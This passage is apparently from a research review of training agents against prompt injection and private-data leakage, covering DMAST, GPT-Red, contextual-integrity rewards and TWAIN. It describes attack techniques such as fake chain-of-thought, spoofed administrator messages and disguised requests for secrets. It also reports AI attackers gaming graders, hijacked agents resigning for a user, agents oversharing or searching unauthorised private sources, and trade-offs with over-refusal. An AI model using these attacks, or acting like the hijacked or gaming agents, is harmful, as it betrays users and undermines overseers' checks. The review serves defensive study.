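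Before any training, Liu and colleagues compared attacks that the agent saw in text, in a screenshot, or in both. The attacker always wrote the same kind of HTML, and software controlled where it appeared. Over 1,000 episodes per condition, Gemma-3-27B leaked personal details in 24.1% of episodes with the attack only in text, 34.4% with it only in the screenshot, and 35.7% with it in both. Nearly all the defensive training described so far used text alone, so it may leave agents vulnerable to attacks in screenshots.

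DMAST trains Gemma-3-12B in three stages. The model first imitates the 27B model's successful episodes as both attacker and defender. For the second stage, the researchers take the 27B model's successful runs on clean pages and insert attacks into those pages. Another model, which sees both versions of each page, writes new reasoning that leads to the original action without mentioning the attack, and the 12B model trains on the result. The third stage is self-play, in which a single set of weights plays both roles, with a different system prompt for each. Sharing weights halves the memory needed, and Liu and colleagues expect that learning to write attacks also helps the model recognise them. It also means that the finished agent has been trained to attack other agents.

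The table covers 28 unseen tasks from MiniWob++, a collection of simple web exercises, and about 100 tasks from the more realistic VisualWebArena. "Leaks" is the attack success rate per episode, and "tasks" is the share of tasks completed safely under attack.

| Defence | MiniWob++ leaks | MiniWob++ tasks | VisualWebArena leaks | VisualWebArena tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 14.0% | 41.2% | 6.2% |
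| Security prompt only | 7.4% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| Training against an attacker that doesn't learn | 14.6% | 21.8% | 30.9% | 8.2% |
| DMAST before self-play | 15.3% | 23.3% | 36.7% | 8.2% |
| DMAST | 10.8% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 10.2% |
| DMAST with security prompt | 4.5% | 25.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

Most of the gain in security came from self-play, which cut leaks on VisualWebArena from 36.7% to 21.4%. The second stage mattered less, since without it the leak rate on MiniWob++ after self-play was 11.2% instead of 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. A developer might also want to skip that stage because an agent that has learned never to mention attacks gives monitoring software less information. SecOPD has the same drawback.

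The security prompt alone prevented more leaks than all three stages of training. On VisualWebArena, it lowered task completion from 6.2% to 3.1%, or from about six tasks to three, and on MiniWob++ it did not reduce completed tasks at all. These results give little support to Liu and colleagues' argument that the prompt worked by making the agent too cautious to act. The better argument for training is that the trained agent completed far more tasks on MiniWob++, and that adding the prompt then more than halved its leaks with almost no loss in completed tasks.

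These tests used the 27B model with fixed weights as the attacker, so they don't show how the finished agent would do against a new attacker trained specifically to beat it.

### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser

In December 2025, OpenAI described an attacker that it had trained by reinforcement learning to hijack the browser agent in Atlas. While reasoning about an attack, the attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns the agent's actions and full reasoning. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again, often several times, before settling on a final version. The agent's reasoning may show why a draft failed, which a bare result of 0 or 1 would not. OpenAI hides this reasoning from outsiders and hopes that access to it will keep the internal attacker ahead of real ones.

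One of the attacks it found harmed the user without stealing any data. An email in the user's inbox directed the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent opened the email, treated it as an instruction and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed, and had already released one such version to all Atlas users when it published the post. It also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. OpenAI seems to alternate between attack and defence, and the post gives no clear sign that both models learn in the same training run.

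The post is good evidence that a trained attacker can find serious and unfamiliar attacks on a real product, since OpenAI had not seen some of the attacker's strategies in human red-teaming or outside reports. It gives no success rates for the old agent or the new one, so it provides no evidence about how much the retraining helped.

### What GPT-Red may edit and see

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies the same idea to most of the settings in which OpenAI's models work. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe its training. (Wallace also led the 2024 work on the instruction hierarchy.)

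GPT-Red can change a single tool result or a small set of unprivileged files. In the tax example, it could rewrite the malicious email, but it couldn't change the user's request, how the mail tool works or a file of standing instructions from the user. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text of whatever it is going to edit. It can also query the defender a limited number of times, and sometimes it sees everything the defender did in response, often with the probability of each token. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, but a stranger sending an email would know far less.

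In another respect, the rules are stricter than real life, because GPT-Red usually has to put its whole attack in one place. Someone with the user's email address can send several emails that work together. DMAST's attacker sometimes learned to do something like this, with one injection that overrode the agent's instructions and a later one that extracted the data.

The attacker has two tools, a terminal and a function that runs a draft attack on the defender. With the terminal, it can write programs that test many variations at once. In one direct injection task, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possible numbers. The researchers compared revising drafts with making independent attempts on IH-Challenge tasks, using a model without special training as the attacker. With the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded on more tasks when it could learn from its earlier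 drafts, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

### The training loop

Each round of self-play has seven steps:

1. Software picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of several defender models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in a tool result, and a goal that suits the task, such as sending a secret key to an outside server. It gives the attacker the information it is allowed to have.
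3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and submits a final version. The system discards the defender's responses to the drafts.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. Software inserts the attack in the chosen place, and the defender continues the task from there.
6. Graders check whether the attacker achieved its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.
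7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The two rewards in step 6 are usually not zero-sum. If the defender abandons its task because of a suspicious email, both the attacker and the defender fail. As in ARLAS, this reward design should discourage over-refusal.

The checks in step 4 matter because an attacker can also earn rewards by cheating. It might break the format of a tool result in a way that no outsider could, or exploit a mistake in the grading. In one direct injection task, the system message banned emojis and symbols. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the grading program counted the Chinese text as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe such tricks as common. They judged their checks highly effective after looking at examples, but they give no error rate. If many invalid attacks got through, the defender would partly be learning to satisfy faulty graders.

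### Ordinary tasks and many defenders

Most of the training environments are adapted from ordinary tasks used to teach models useful work. Software pauses a research or programming task at one tool call and lets GPT-Red edit the tool's output. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to write each scenario from scratch, and the defender practises resisting injections in the kinds of work it is learning to do. The text environments cover web browsing, connected services such as Gmail and Google Calendar, functions defined by outside developers, and coding.

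In other environments, GPT-Red can use an image generator to alter an advertisement or a comment on a web page, or to produce a document such as a coffee shop receipt containing a malicious web address. If its image replaces one that the user needs, the new image must keep the facts in the original. There are also direct injection tasks, which extend IH-Challenge, and jailbreaking tasks.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as RL-Hammer and PISmith did. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single trick would work on all of them. When they trained an early version against nine frozen models, attacks that succeeded on one model did not always succeed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. They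 also read GPT-Red's attacks and found them diverse, but they report no measurement of strategies like PIPETTE's.

A smaller experiment gives the most direct evidence for self-play. The researchers trained a small GPT-5 model on IH-Challenge tasks against three kinds of attacker: one with fixed weights, one with fixed weights that could test its drafts, and one that learned alongside the defender. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most resistant to direct injections it had not trained on. Training together also helped the attacker. Later versions of that attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, while attackers that trained without a learning opponent did worse against unfamiliar models.

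The full version of GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against earlier models up to and including GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues say this took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model in the GPT-5 series, which they believe makes it the largest documented safety training run. They don't give the amount in GPU hours.

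### How strong the attacker is

The most distinctive attack GPT-Red found imitates the defender's own reasoning. Wallace and colleagues call it fake chain-of-thought. In one case, GPT-Red wrote a search result containing what looked like the defender's private notes. The notes cited an invented policy and concluded that the defender had to run a certain command. The defender treated this conclusion as its own and sent out simulated user data. Ye and colleagues independently found the same kind of attack, which their theory of role confusion would predict.

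OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a 2025 public competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Some of this difference comes from being able to test attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never generate.

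GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and talks to customers on Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red sent the agent messages with fabricated data that made them appear to come from an administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

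### GPT-5.6 under attack

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in GPT-Red's self-play. It learned from the output of a fully trained attacker, much as PIPETTE's defenders did.

In one of several tests, Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack each model from GPT-5.3 onwards in the competition scenarios, which they had kept out of training. GPT-Red could revise its attacks as it went. Its success rate fell with every release and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. That figure is an average over attempts, so it isn't comparable with the 84% for GPT-5.1, which was the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 34% over ten attempts and 87% over fifty. The real figures are probably lower, but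 the researchers don't report the share of scenarios in which GPT-5.6 eventually failed. They note that their test left out the safeguards that surround the model in OpenAI's products, which would make real attacks harder.

Another set of tests replayed saved attacks. The researchers sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked on an earlier defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one data set from each kind of task, and all injections in coding tasks, out of its training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks on every test and 89% on its best. The improvement on coding is evidence that the model learned something more general than the attacks in its training data. A large share of the attacks still worked on the hardest test, though grading errors may account for some of them.

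On direct injections, resistance to fake chain-of-thought attacks rose the most, from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had known about this class of attack for several releases and trained against it, so the figure mainly shows that training can fix a known weakness. According to the announcement, only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

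Tests on saved attacks tend to exaggerate progress. The attacks were saved because they worked on an earlier model, and attacks don't always transfer between models, so a new model would probably resist some of them without special training. The competition exercise avoids this problem because GPT-Red wrote new attacks for each model. But like most of the tests, it has another weakness, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and may have become familiar with their style.

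The researchers' best answer to this is a test on attacks written by people. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in the competition's data set, apart from one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. This makes it less likely that the model learned only to recognise GPT-Red. But the attacks were written against older models, and nobody revised them in response to GPT-5.6.

### How much of the gain came from GPT-Red

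OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the share of attacks that each successive model resisted in two collections of known attacks.

| Model | Attacks planted in connected services | Attacks planted in search and function results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

More than 90% of the improvement on connected services came with GPT-5.2. OpenAI's accounts differ on whether attacks from the automated attackers had entered training by then. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red's predecessors contributed as early as GPT-5.2, while OpenAI said in its announcement that they first contributed to GPT-5.3. If the announcement is right, most of the improvement had some other cause.

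The table also can't isolate the effect of the finished GPT-Red, which first contributed to GPT-5.6. GPT-5.5 had already reached 100% on connected services, and its score on the harder test is missing. (Greater size doesn't explain the results either. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model, resisted 94.6% of the attacks on search and function results, more than Sol did.)

Successive models differ in their general training as well as in the attacks they were trained on. OpenAI reports, for example, that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though it rarely does so. To separate the effects, OpenAI would have to train the same model twice, once with GPT-Red's attacks and once without. The experiment on the small GPT-5 model comes close to this, but only for direct injections.

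OpenAI's jailbreak test results are one indirect sign that the attack training mattered. GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaking than on prompt injection, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did. If greater capability alone made models harder to fool, resistance to jailbreaks would probably have improved too.

OpenAI says that the training did not affect normal capabilities and that it tested specifically for over-refusal, which Wallace and colleagues also list among the things they measured. But neither the announcement nor the paper, including its appendices, gives a figure for over-refusal or reports how often GPT-5.6 completed the user's task while under attack. Rewarding the defender for finishing its work should help, but the numbers matter because the most robust version of GPT-5 Mini in the IH-Challenge experiments was also the least helpful.

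### The claim of a self-reinforcing cycle

Wallace and colleagues believe they have started a "flywheel" for safety. A stronger attacker produces better training data, which makes the next model more robust, and the more robust model forces the next attacker to become stronger. Their experiments support both effects within a single training run, and the steady fall in GPT-Red's success rate from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 is consistent with this cycle.

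But a more robust defender can also make it harder for the attacker to learn, because successes become rare. At a success rate of 0.05%, 99.6% of GRPO's groups of eight attempts would contain no successful attack. To compensate, GPT-Red can test many drafts before it submits one, and it can also train against weaker models, as RL-Hammer's attacker did. OpenAI has not published results for an attacker trained against GPT-5.6, so it is unclear whether these methods are enough.

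Such an attacker would also be a harder test of GPT-5.6 than any in the paper. GPT-Red could revise its attacks on GPT-5.6 within each scenario, but it had been trained against older models. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker against the finished GPT-5-Mini-R, the attacker's success rate kept rising. If each new attacker kept breaking the latest model, OpenAI would still benefit, because it could find the weaknesses first. But that would not mean the models were becoming safe against outside attackers, who need only one weakness that OpenAI's attacker missed.

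Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks that unfold over several turns, and they plan to expand both. Until they do, it is more likely to miss weaknesses in those areas. Images may be more urgent for browser agents, because Liu and colleagues found that an attack was considerably more likely to succeed in a screenshot than in the page's text.

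## Experiments on keeping private data private

GPT-Red's training tasks include attempts to extract private data, but an agent can also reveal private data when nobody is attacking it. For example, an agent booking a hotel room might mention the user's recent surgery because it read about it in an email. Unlike an agent that obeys an injected instruction, this one is following the right person's instructions but misjudges what information the task requires. Learning to ignore planted text doesn't obviously help, because there is none in this case. Researchers have therefore developed separate training methods and tests for oversharing.

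### Contextual integrity

Most of this work relies on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means the proper flow of information rather than secrecy. A flow is proper if it fits the norms of its setting, and five parameters describe each flow. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an agent that books a treatment appointment.

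| Parameter | In the booking |
|---|---|
| Sender | The patient, through the agent |
| Recipient | The clinic |
| Subject (the person the information is about) | The patient |
| Type of information | Name, preferred treatment, doctor's referral |
| Condition of transfer | Only for arranging the appointment, and in line with medical privacy law |

The agent can also see the full details of the patient's insurance coverage. It should leave these out of the booking form, because the clinic doesn't need them to arrange the appointment.

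Changing any one parameter can make a proper flow of information improper. The agent may put the referral on the clinic's form but not on a hotel's, because the recipient is different. It may give the clinic the patient's own medical history but not their sister's. If a friend shared a detail on condition that the user ask before repeating it, the agent needs the friend's consent even when all the other parameters are proper. A filter that blocks medical terms would get several of these cases wrong.

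### Rewards for sharing the right details

Lan and colleagues treat these judgments as a reasoning problem that a model can practise. They had GPT-4 write 729 short cases, 590 of them for training. Each has a task, some information that the task requires and some that the agent should withhold, all mixed together without labels. The model reasons about each detail and then writes its message, and a program searches the message for keywords. The reward is

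R = |A_present|/|A| − |D_present|/|D|,

where A is the set of required keywords, D is the set of restricted ones, and "present" marks those that appear in the message. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

In one case, the user wants to book a restaurant for a private event. The restaurant needs a name, a date and the number of guests, but not the user's finances or medical history. If each detail has one keyword, a message with only the three required details earns a reward of 1. Adding the medical history lowers the reward to 0.5. Sharing everything and sharing nothing both earn 0, so the model can't earn a reward by doing either. But the formula counts all restricted details equally, however sensitive they are, and a complete message with one leak scores higher than a message that reveals nothing.

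Lan and colleagues used GRPO to train several small models on this reward. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of test messages that contained no restricted information rose from 46.9% to 75.0%. The share that contained all the required information rose from 62.5% to 67.2%, and the share that met both conditions rose from 29.7% to 48.4%.

The gains from training also transferred to PrivacyLens, a benchmark with much longer contexts in which the agent takes an action such as sending a message. Of the responses a judge model rated helpful, 52.4% initially leaked something sensitive. That share fell to 45.7% when the prompt told the model to reason about contextual integrity, and to 33.9% after training. Average helpfulness hardly changed (1.99 out of 3 before training and 2.08 after).

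Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, designed a reward that never lets a model trade a leak for helpfulness. If L is the fraction of sensitive items that a message reveals and H is its helpfulness from 0 to 1, the reward is

R = −min(L^α + H^β + b₁, 1) if L > 0, and R = b₂ + (1 − b₂)H^β if L = 0.

Because the exponent α is below 1, small leaks are penalized disproportionately. With α = 0.5, revealing one item in ten counts as 0.32 rather than 0.1. Among messages that leak, greater helpfulness never raises the score and usually lowers it. A message that leaks nothing scores at least b₂, a positive constant, even if it is useless.

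PrivAct uses this reward to rank the outputs of three cooperating models that write, check and revise a message, then trains each model by preference optimisation. Leakage fell by up to 12.32% with similar helpfulness. The training data and the main test both came from PrivacyLens, so this is weaker evidence of generalisation than Lan and colleagues' result. However, Cheng and colleagues also report gains on a benchmark with different scenarios.

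### When people decide what counts as a leak

Both methods depend on lists of sensitive items and on a program or language model to check for them. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) argue in *PrivacyAlign* that human judgment partly defines what a privacy violation is, so people should supply the training signal. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of agent responses. Annotators marked whether each response leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed, chose the better response and explained why. Two annotators agreed 78% of the time on whether a response contained a leak. Some of the disagreement is probably about privacy norms themselves, in which case no agent could satisfy everyone.

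Tamber and colleagues turned the annotations into a reward by having a judge model compare pairs of new responses to the same task. The judge is given what people wrote about the two original responses and rates its preference from −2 to +2. A response's reward is its average rating against the others in its group. Very short responses lose up to four points, because a model could otherwise avoid leaks by writing almost nothing. The judge starts as a copy of the model in training, so the model can't be improving merely by imitating a more capable one.

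The table shows how commercial models available in June 2026 handled private information in the 200 test cases. The first figure in each cell comes from an ordinary prompt and the second from one that asks for care with privacy. A "clean" response leaks no private information and omits nothing important.

| Model | Leaks | Omissions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% → 14.5% | 18.3% → 17.5% | 63.2% → 70.7% |
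| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% → 22.8% | 10.8% → 16.5% | 57.9% → 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.9% → 21.1% | 17.3% → 19.0% | 56.9% → 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.1% → 18.6% | 36.8% → 35.6% | 44.9% → 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% → 30.3% | 36.1% → 32.6% | 37.3% → 47.9% |

Even the best model leaked in about one case in seven with the privacy prompt. These rates don't show how often agents overshare in ordinary use, because Tamber and colleagues kept only scenarios in which other models had leaked. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both test subjects and judges. Gemini scored poorly, which suggests that favouritism didn't affect the results much, but the test can't rule it out.

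The next table shows the effect of training on two small open models under the ordinary prompt. CI-RL is Lan and colleagues' keyword method. The "learned reward" comes from a separate model that Tamber and colleagues trained to predict the annotators' judgments.

| Model and training | Leaks | Omissions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no privacy training | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, CI-RL | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
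| Qwen3-8B, learned reward | 46.8% | 59.3% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, judge with annotations | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, no privacy training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, CI-RL | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, learned reward | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, judge with annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

CI-RL cut leaks substantially, but Tamber and colleagues found that it did so largely by withholding information the recipient needed, a failure similar to over-refusal. On Nemotron, the judge with annotations halved leaks without increasing omissions. On Qwen3-8B, omissions rose with every reward tested, and the annotation method produced only about five more clean responses out of 200 than CI-RL. The comparison also favours the annotation method because it was trained on scenarios from the same source as the test, while CI-RL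 was trained on its own older data.

### Revealing a secret without naming it

An agent can reveal private information without typing it. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants glucose test strips and whose emails also mention a recent divorce. The store has to learn about the diabetes but doesn't need to know about the divorce. An agent could reveal the divorce by typing "for recently divorced women" into the search box, or by searching only for the strips and then clicking on a category for divorce parties.

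Roh and colleagues ran agents based on three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o) on 180 shopping tasks on the live Amazon and eBay sites, for a total of 1,080 runs. Although nobody attacked the agents, they revealed irrelevant details from the user's request in every configuration, about five times as often through clicks and scrolling as through text. Telling them not to didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. When the researchers removed the irrelevant details by hand, task success rose by up to 17.9%, so privacy and usefulness don't always conflict.

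The count of revealing clicks may be too high, because GPT-4o-mini, which did the counting, had access to the user's private details and the agent's stated next goal. A store would see only the clicks and might not be able to interpret them. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) also found that web agents based on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude used sensitive information when the task didn't require it. In that test, a privacy prompt did reduce leakage.

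In *Indistinguishable Agents*, He, Hou and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind PIPETTE, trained agents to avoid these indirect leaks. Their method, TWAIN, creates two versions of a task that differ only in private facts. In one example, a user wants cheap gardening gloves and mentions that their pension fund has collapsed and their daughter is addicted to opioids. In the other version, the user has a small side business and the daughter has migraines. If the agent behaves the same way in both, an observer can't tell from its behavior which version is true.

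Facts that the task requires, such as the diabetes of someone buying glucose strips, are the same in both versions, so revealing them doesn't count against the agent. Someone still has to decide which facts the task requires, and that decision depends on human norms.

A language model with fixed weights reads everything the store could see and judges which version it came from. Its answer gives an estimate of

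ℓ = log P(v | true version) − log P(v | twin version),

where v is the store's view of the agent's behaviour. The agent's reward is

r = Succ − λ · clip(ℓ, 0, κ),

where Succ is task success from 0 to 1, and clip limits ℓ to between 0 and κ. The main experiment used λ = 0.5 and κ = 3. If several outsiders can see the agent's actions, the penalty adds up over all of them.

Before training, the agent in the gloves example told the store's shopping assistant that the customer was retired and had financial difficulties. A judge looking for named secrets passed this message because it doesn't mention the pension fund. But ℓ was 3.37, so the message was about 29 times as likely in the true version as in the twin. After clipping, the penalty is 1.5, so the agent would get −0.5 even if it bought the right gloves, which is worse than the 0 it would get for failing without revealing anything.

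He, Hou and colleagues measure leakage by the observer's advantage, |2p − 1|, where p is the share of correct guesses between the two versions. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0%, and always guessing correctly gives 100%. They prove that if the exact value of ℓ averages J, no observer can have an advantage above √(J/2), whichever of the agent's actions it studies. An average of 0.02 would limit the advantage to 10%. But training uses only a language model's estimate of ℓ, so the guarantee doesn't apply directly to the trained agent.

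The table shows how well Qwen3-32B, which was not used in training, could tell the versions apart on 128 shopping tasks. In each task, an agent had to find suitable products by talking to the store's assistant. All the agents are versions of Qwen3-8B.

| Agent | Observer's advantage | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.9% | 58.6% |
| Privacy prompt | 78.9% | 62.3% |
| AirGapAgent (filters the user's data first) | 1.2% | 35.2% |
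| Trained on task success only | 91.0% | 87.7% |
| Trained with a penalty for naming secrets | 50.8% | 90.2% |
| PA-DR (penalises leaks in search queries) | 86.3% | 91.2% |
| TWAIN | 3.1% | 83.8% |

The observer guessed correctly about 90% of the time without a defence and about 52% of the time against TWAIN. TWAIN's agent completed far more tasks than the untrained agent because it had practised shopping. The fairer comparison is with the agent trained only on task success, whose completion rate was about four percentage points higher than that of TWAIN's agent.

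Training only for task success made leakage worse. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) reports the same effect in research agents, whose web searches can reveal private information. The paper's method, PA-DR, reduced those leaks and improved task success. PA-DR did badly in the shopping test because it checks only search queries, and the shopping agents leaked almost entirely through their messages to the assistant.

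TWAIN was less effective when the agent had to write a message to someone. In those tests, the observer's advantage fell from 59.1% to 19.4%, so the observer still guessed correctly about 60% of the time. Helpfulness fell from 2.75 to 2.60 out of 3. All the tests were simulations with one training run per method, and the store's assistant asked only a scripted question.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about what a defence needs. In its experiments, models correctly refused to reveal a secret from their context, but their other outputs still gave information about it to an attacker who had studied the model beforehand. Preventing this would require the model's outputs to be almost the same whatever the secret is. The paper leaves open how to train a model to do this for secrets in ordinary language, because nobody can list all the alternative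 secrets. TWAIN's observer only has to choose between two known versions, which is easier than a real observer's task, but the agent also has less to hide from it.

### Guarding a secret against planted requests

Planted text adds an attacker who asks for the data. In Rahman and Kim's experiment, which disguised requests for a secret as routine steps, the secret had no legitimate use in the task. Any outgoing copy was a leak, so the agent didn't have to make a difficult judgment about what norms allowed it to share.

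The disguised requests were also tested on a tool-using agent based on Llama-3.1-8B. The agent leaked private data in 21.2% of trials with no defence, 38.8% when the untrusted page had its own marked channel, and 32.5% after SecAlign training. Neither defence brought leakage close to zero, but these results don't show that the defences increased it, because each figure comes from a single run and identical runs of an earlier experiment differed by eight percentage points.

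Rahman and Kim also tested a standard, openly worded injection to check that they had set SecAlign up correctly. The undefended model obeyed it in all 20 trials, while the SecAlign model never did. The training worked on the kind of attack it was designed for but did not generalise to a disguised request in a tool-using agent. SecAlign was trained on text tasks, so both the agent setting and the disguised attack were unfamiliar to it.

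A more explicit confidentiality policy did help GPT-4o. When Rahman and Kim listed ways the secret could leak and added that the agent must not transmit it "in any form", leakage fell from 31.9% to zero in 120 trials. When they kept the list but removed that phrase, leakage rose to 48.8%. The list alone gave no protection, and a defence that depends on one phrase may fail against a new kind of request.

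The agent failed even though the disguised pages contained enough clues to detect the attack. A separate GPT-4o-mini model, instructed to look for requests to reveal or encode a secret, flagged all 80 disguised pages and no clean ones. Its instructions gave it an advantage by describing the kind of attack to expect. PIPETTE's written checks are meant to train the acting model to look for attacks in a similar way, but nobody has tested that model on these pages.

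Two restrictions outside the model worked better. One allowed data to go only to approved destinations, which blocks every such leak by design but also blocks legitimate messages to anyone else. The other was a simple version of CaMeL, in which the model that read the page was never given the secret. None of the 80 disguised attacks succeeded against it, and it summarised nine out of ten clean pages properly, though summarising isn't the kind of task that is hard to do with CaMeL.

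Rahman and Kim also tried three of the disguises and one other attack on the ChatGPT product. It leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, but they couldn't tell whether the model, a filter or something else was responsible. With so few trials, the true leak rate could be as high as about 7%.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, offer a simple way to think about these differences. A defence can remove the secret or forbidden action from the model's input, or leave it there and rely on the model to behave. If q is the probability that it remains visible, the overall risk is

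R = q · p_open + (1 − q) · p_closed,

where p_open is the chance of a violation when it is visible and p_closed is the chance when it isn't. Training against injection lowers p_open. Filtering the input lowers q, and p_closed should be almost zero because the model would have to invent the secret.

One study tested six defences on two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, in 576 runs. In one set of cases, the model's input contained another customer's secret and a request to reveal it. The models leaked the secret in 3 of 16 attacks with no defence, 9 of 16 when markers labelled the text as untrusted, and none when software removed the secret first. In another set, a tool result named a forbidden action. The models proposed that action in 15 of 16 attacks with no defence, 11 of 16 with markers, and none when software had removed it.

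The zeros were almost guaranteed, because success required the model to repeat an exact string it had never seen. The sample is too small to establish that markers increase leaks. Alpay and Alpay tested no trained defence, so the experiment doesn't show how far training can lower p_open. Removal also works only for data that the task doesn't need.

### Does training against injection reduce oversharing?

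None of these studies tested whether training against injection also reduces oversharing, or whether privacy training makes a model resist injection. The injection-defence studies measured attacks and ordinary task completion but not what agents revealed unprompted, and the privacy studies measured leaks without an attacker.

Training against prompt injection and training for privacy may each help with the other problem. ARLAS penalised its browser agent for typing personal details into a page, which might also make it more careful on pages without injections. An agent trained in contextual integrity might refuse to send tax documents to a stranger, however the request is worded, because a stranger shouldn't have them. But Rahman and Kim's disguised requests make the leak look like part of the task, so they could also fool an agent that decides whether to share data by considering what the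 sharing is for.

Training against prompt injection could also increase oversharing. Many of the newer methods reward the agent for finishing the user's task, and rewarding only task success raised leakage in both the shopping and research experiments. Researchers could test this fairly easily by running *PrivacyAlign*'s 200 cases on an open model before and after Meta-SecAlign or PIPETTE training.

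*GapLeak* (2026) describes web agents that, when they lack information they need, search private sources the user hadn't authorised. A manipulated website then induces them to disclose what they have collected. Instructions to use only the minimum necessary data reduced these disclosures only partly, and the agents completed fewer tasks.

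## Independent tests by adaptive attackers and human competitors

Most of the success rates given so far come from the people who built the defence being tested. They know its design best, but have little reason to keep attacking it once the results look good. Since 2025, other researchers have attacked models and defences they didn't build, using search programs, trained attackers and contests with cash prizes. AI companies sponsored the contests and some of their employees worked on the studies, so these tests are independent of the defences' inventors but not of the industry.

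### Why the attacker should go last

A developer has to settle on a defence before releasing it. An attacker can then study the finished defence and keep trying until something works. Suppose X is the set of all texts an attacker could plant in a particular case, A is the set of attacks in a benchmark, and s(x) is 1 if text x hijacks the agent and 0 if it doesn't. Then

max_{x ∈ A} s(x) ≤ max_{x ∈ X} s(x).

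The benchmark measures how well a defence resists the attacks it includes, while the user's safety depends on the best attack a determined attacker can find. A high attack success rate on a benchmark therefore proves that a defence is weak, but a low one may only mean that the benchmark left out an attack that would work.

Computer security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. Researchers who study image classifiers took years to adopt this standard, and simple variants of known attacks regularly broke their published defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that work on language models has repeated the mistake. They add that no test can prove a defence robust, so a good test involves trying very hard to break it.

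### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some add wording or delimiters to the prompt, some filter the input or output, and some use a check that is supposed to be hidden from the attacker. The other three, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and a jailbreak defence called Circuit Breakers, train the model itself. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

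All the attacks follow the same loop: propose some candidates, score them, select the promising ones and use them to write more. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- The gradient attack was GCG, which they used on only one defence because such attacks are still unreliable on language models.
- The reinforcement learning attack trained an attacker model by GRPO. For each case, the attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts, and saw the defended model's output and a score after each attempt.
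- The search attack had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite earlier injections, while another model rated each result from 1 to 10. The program kept the best injections of different lengths and styles, so that the search wouldn't settle on one idea too early.
- The human attack was an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows results for the search attack on 80 AgentDojo cases. Except in the first row, each figure is the share of cases in which the search succeeded within 800 queries.

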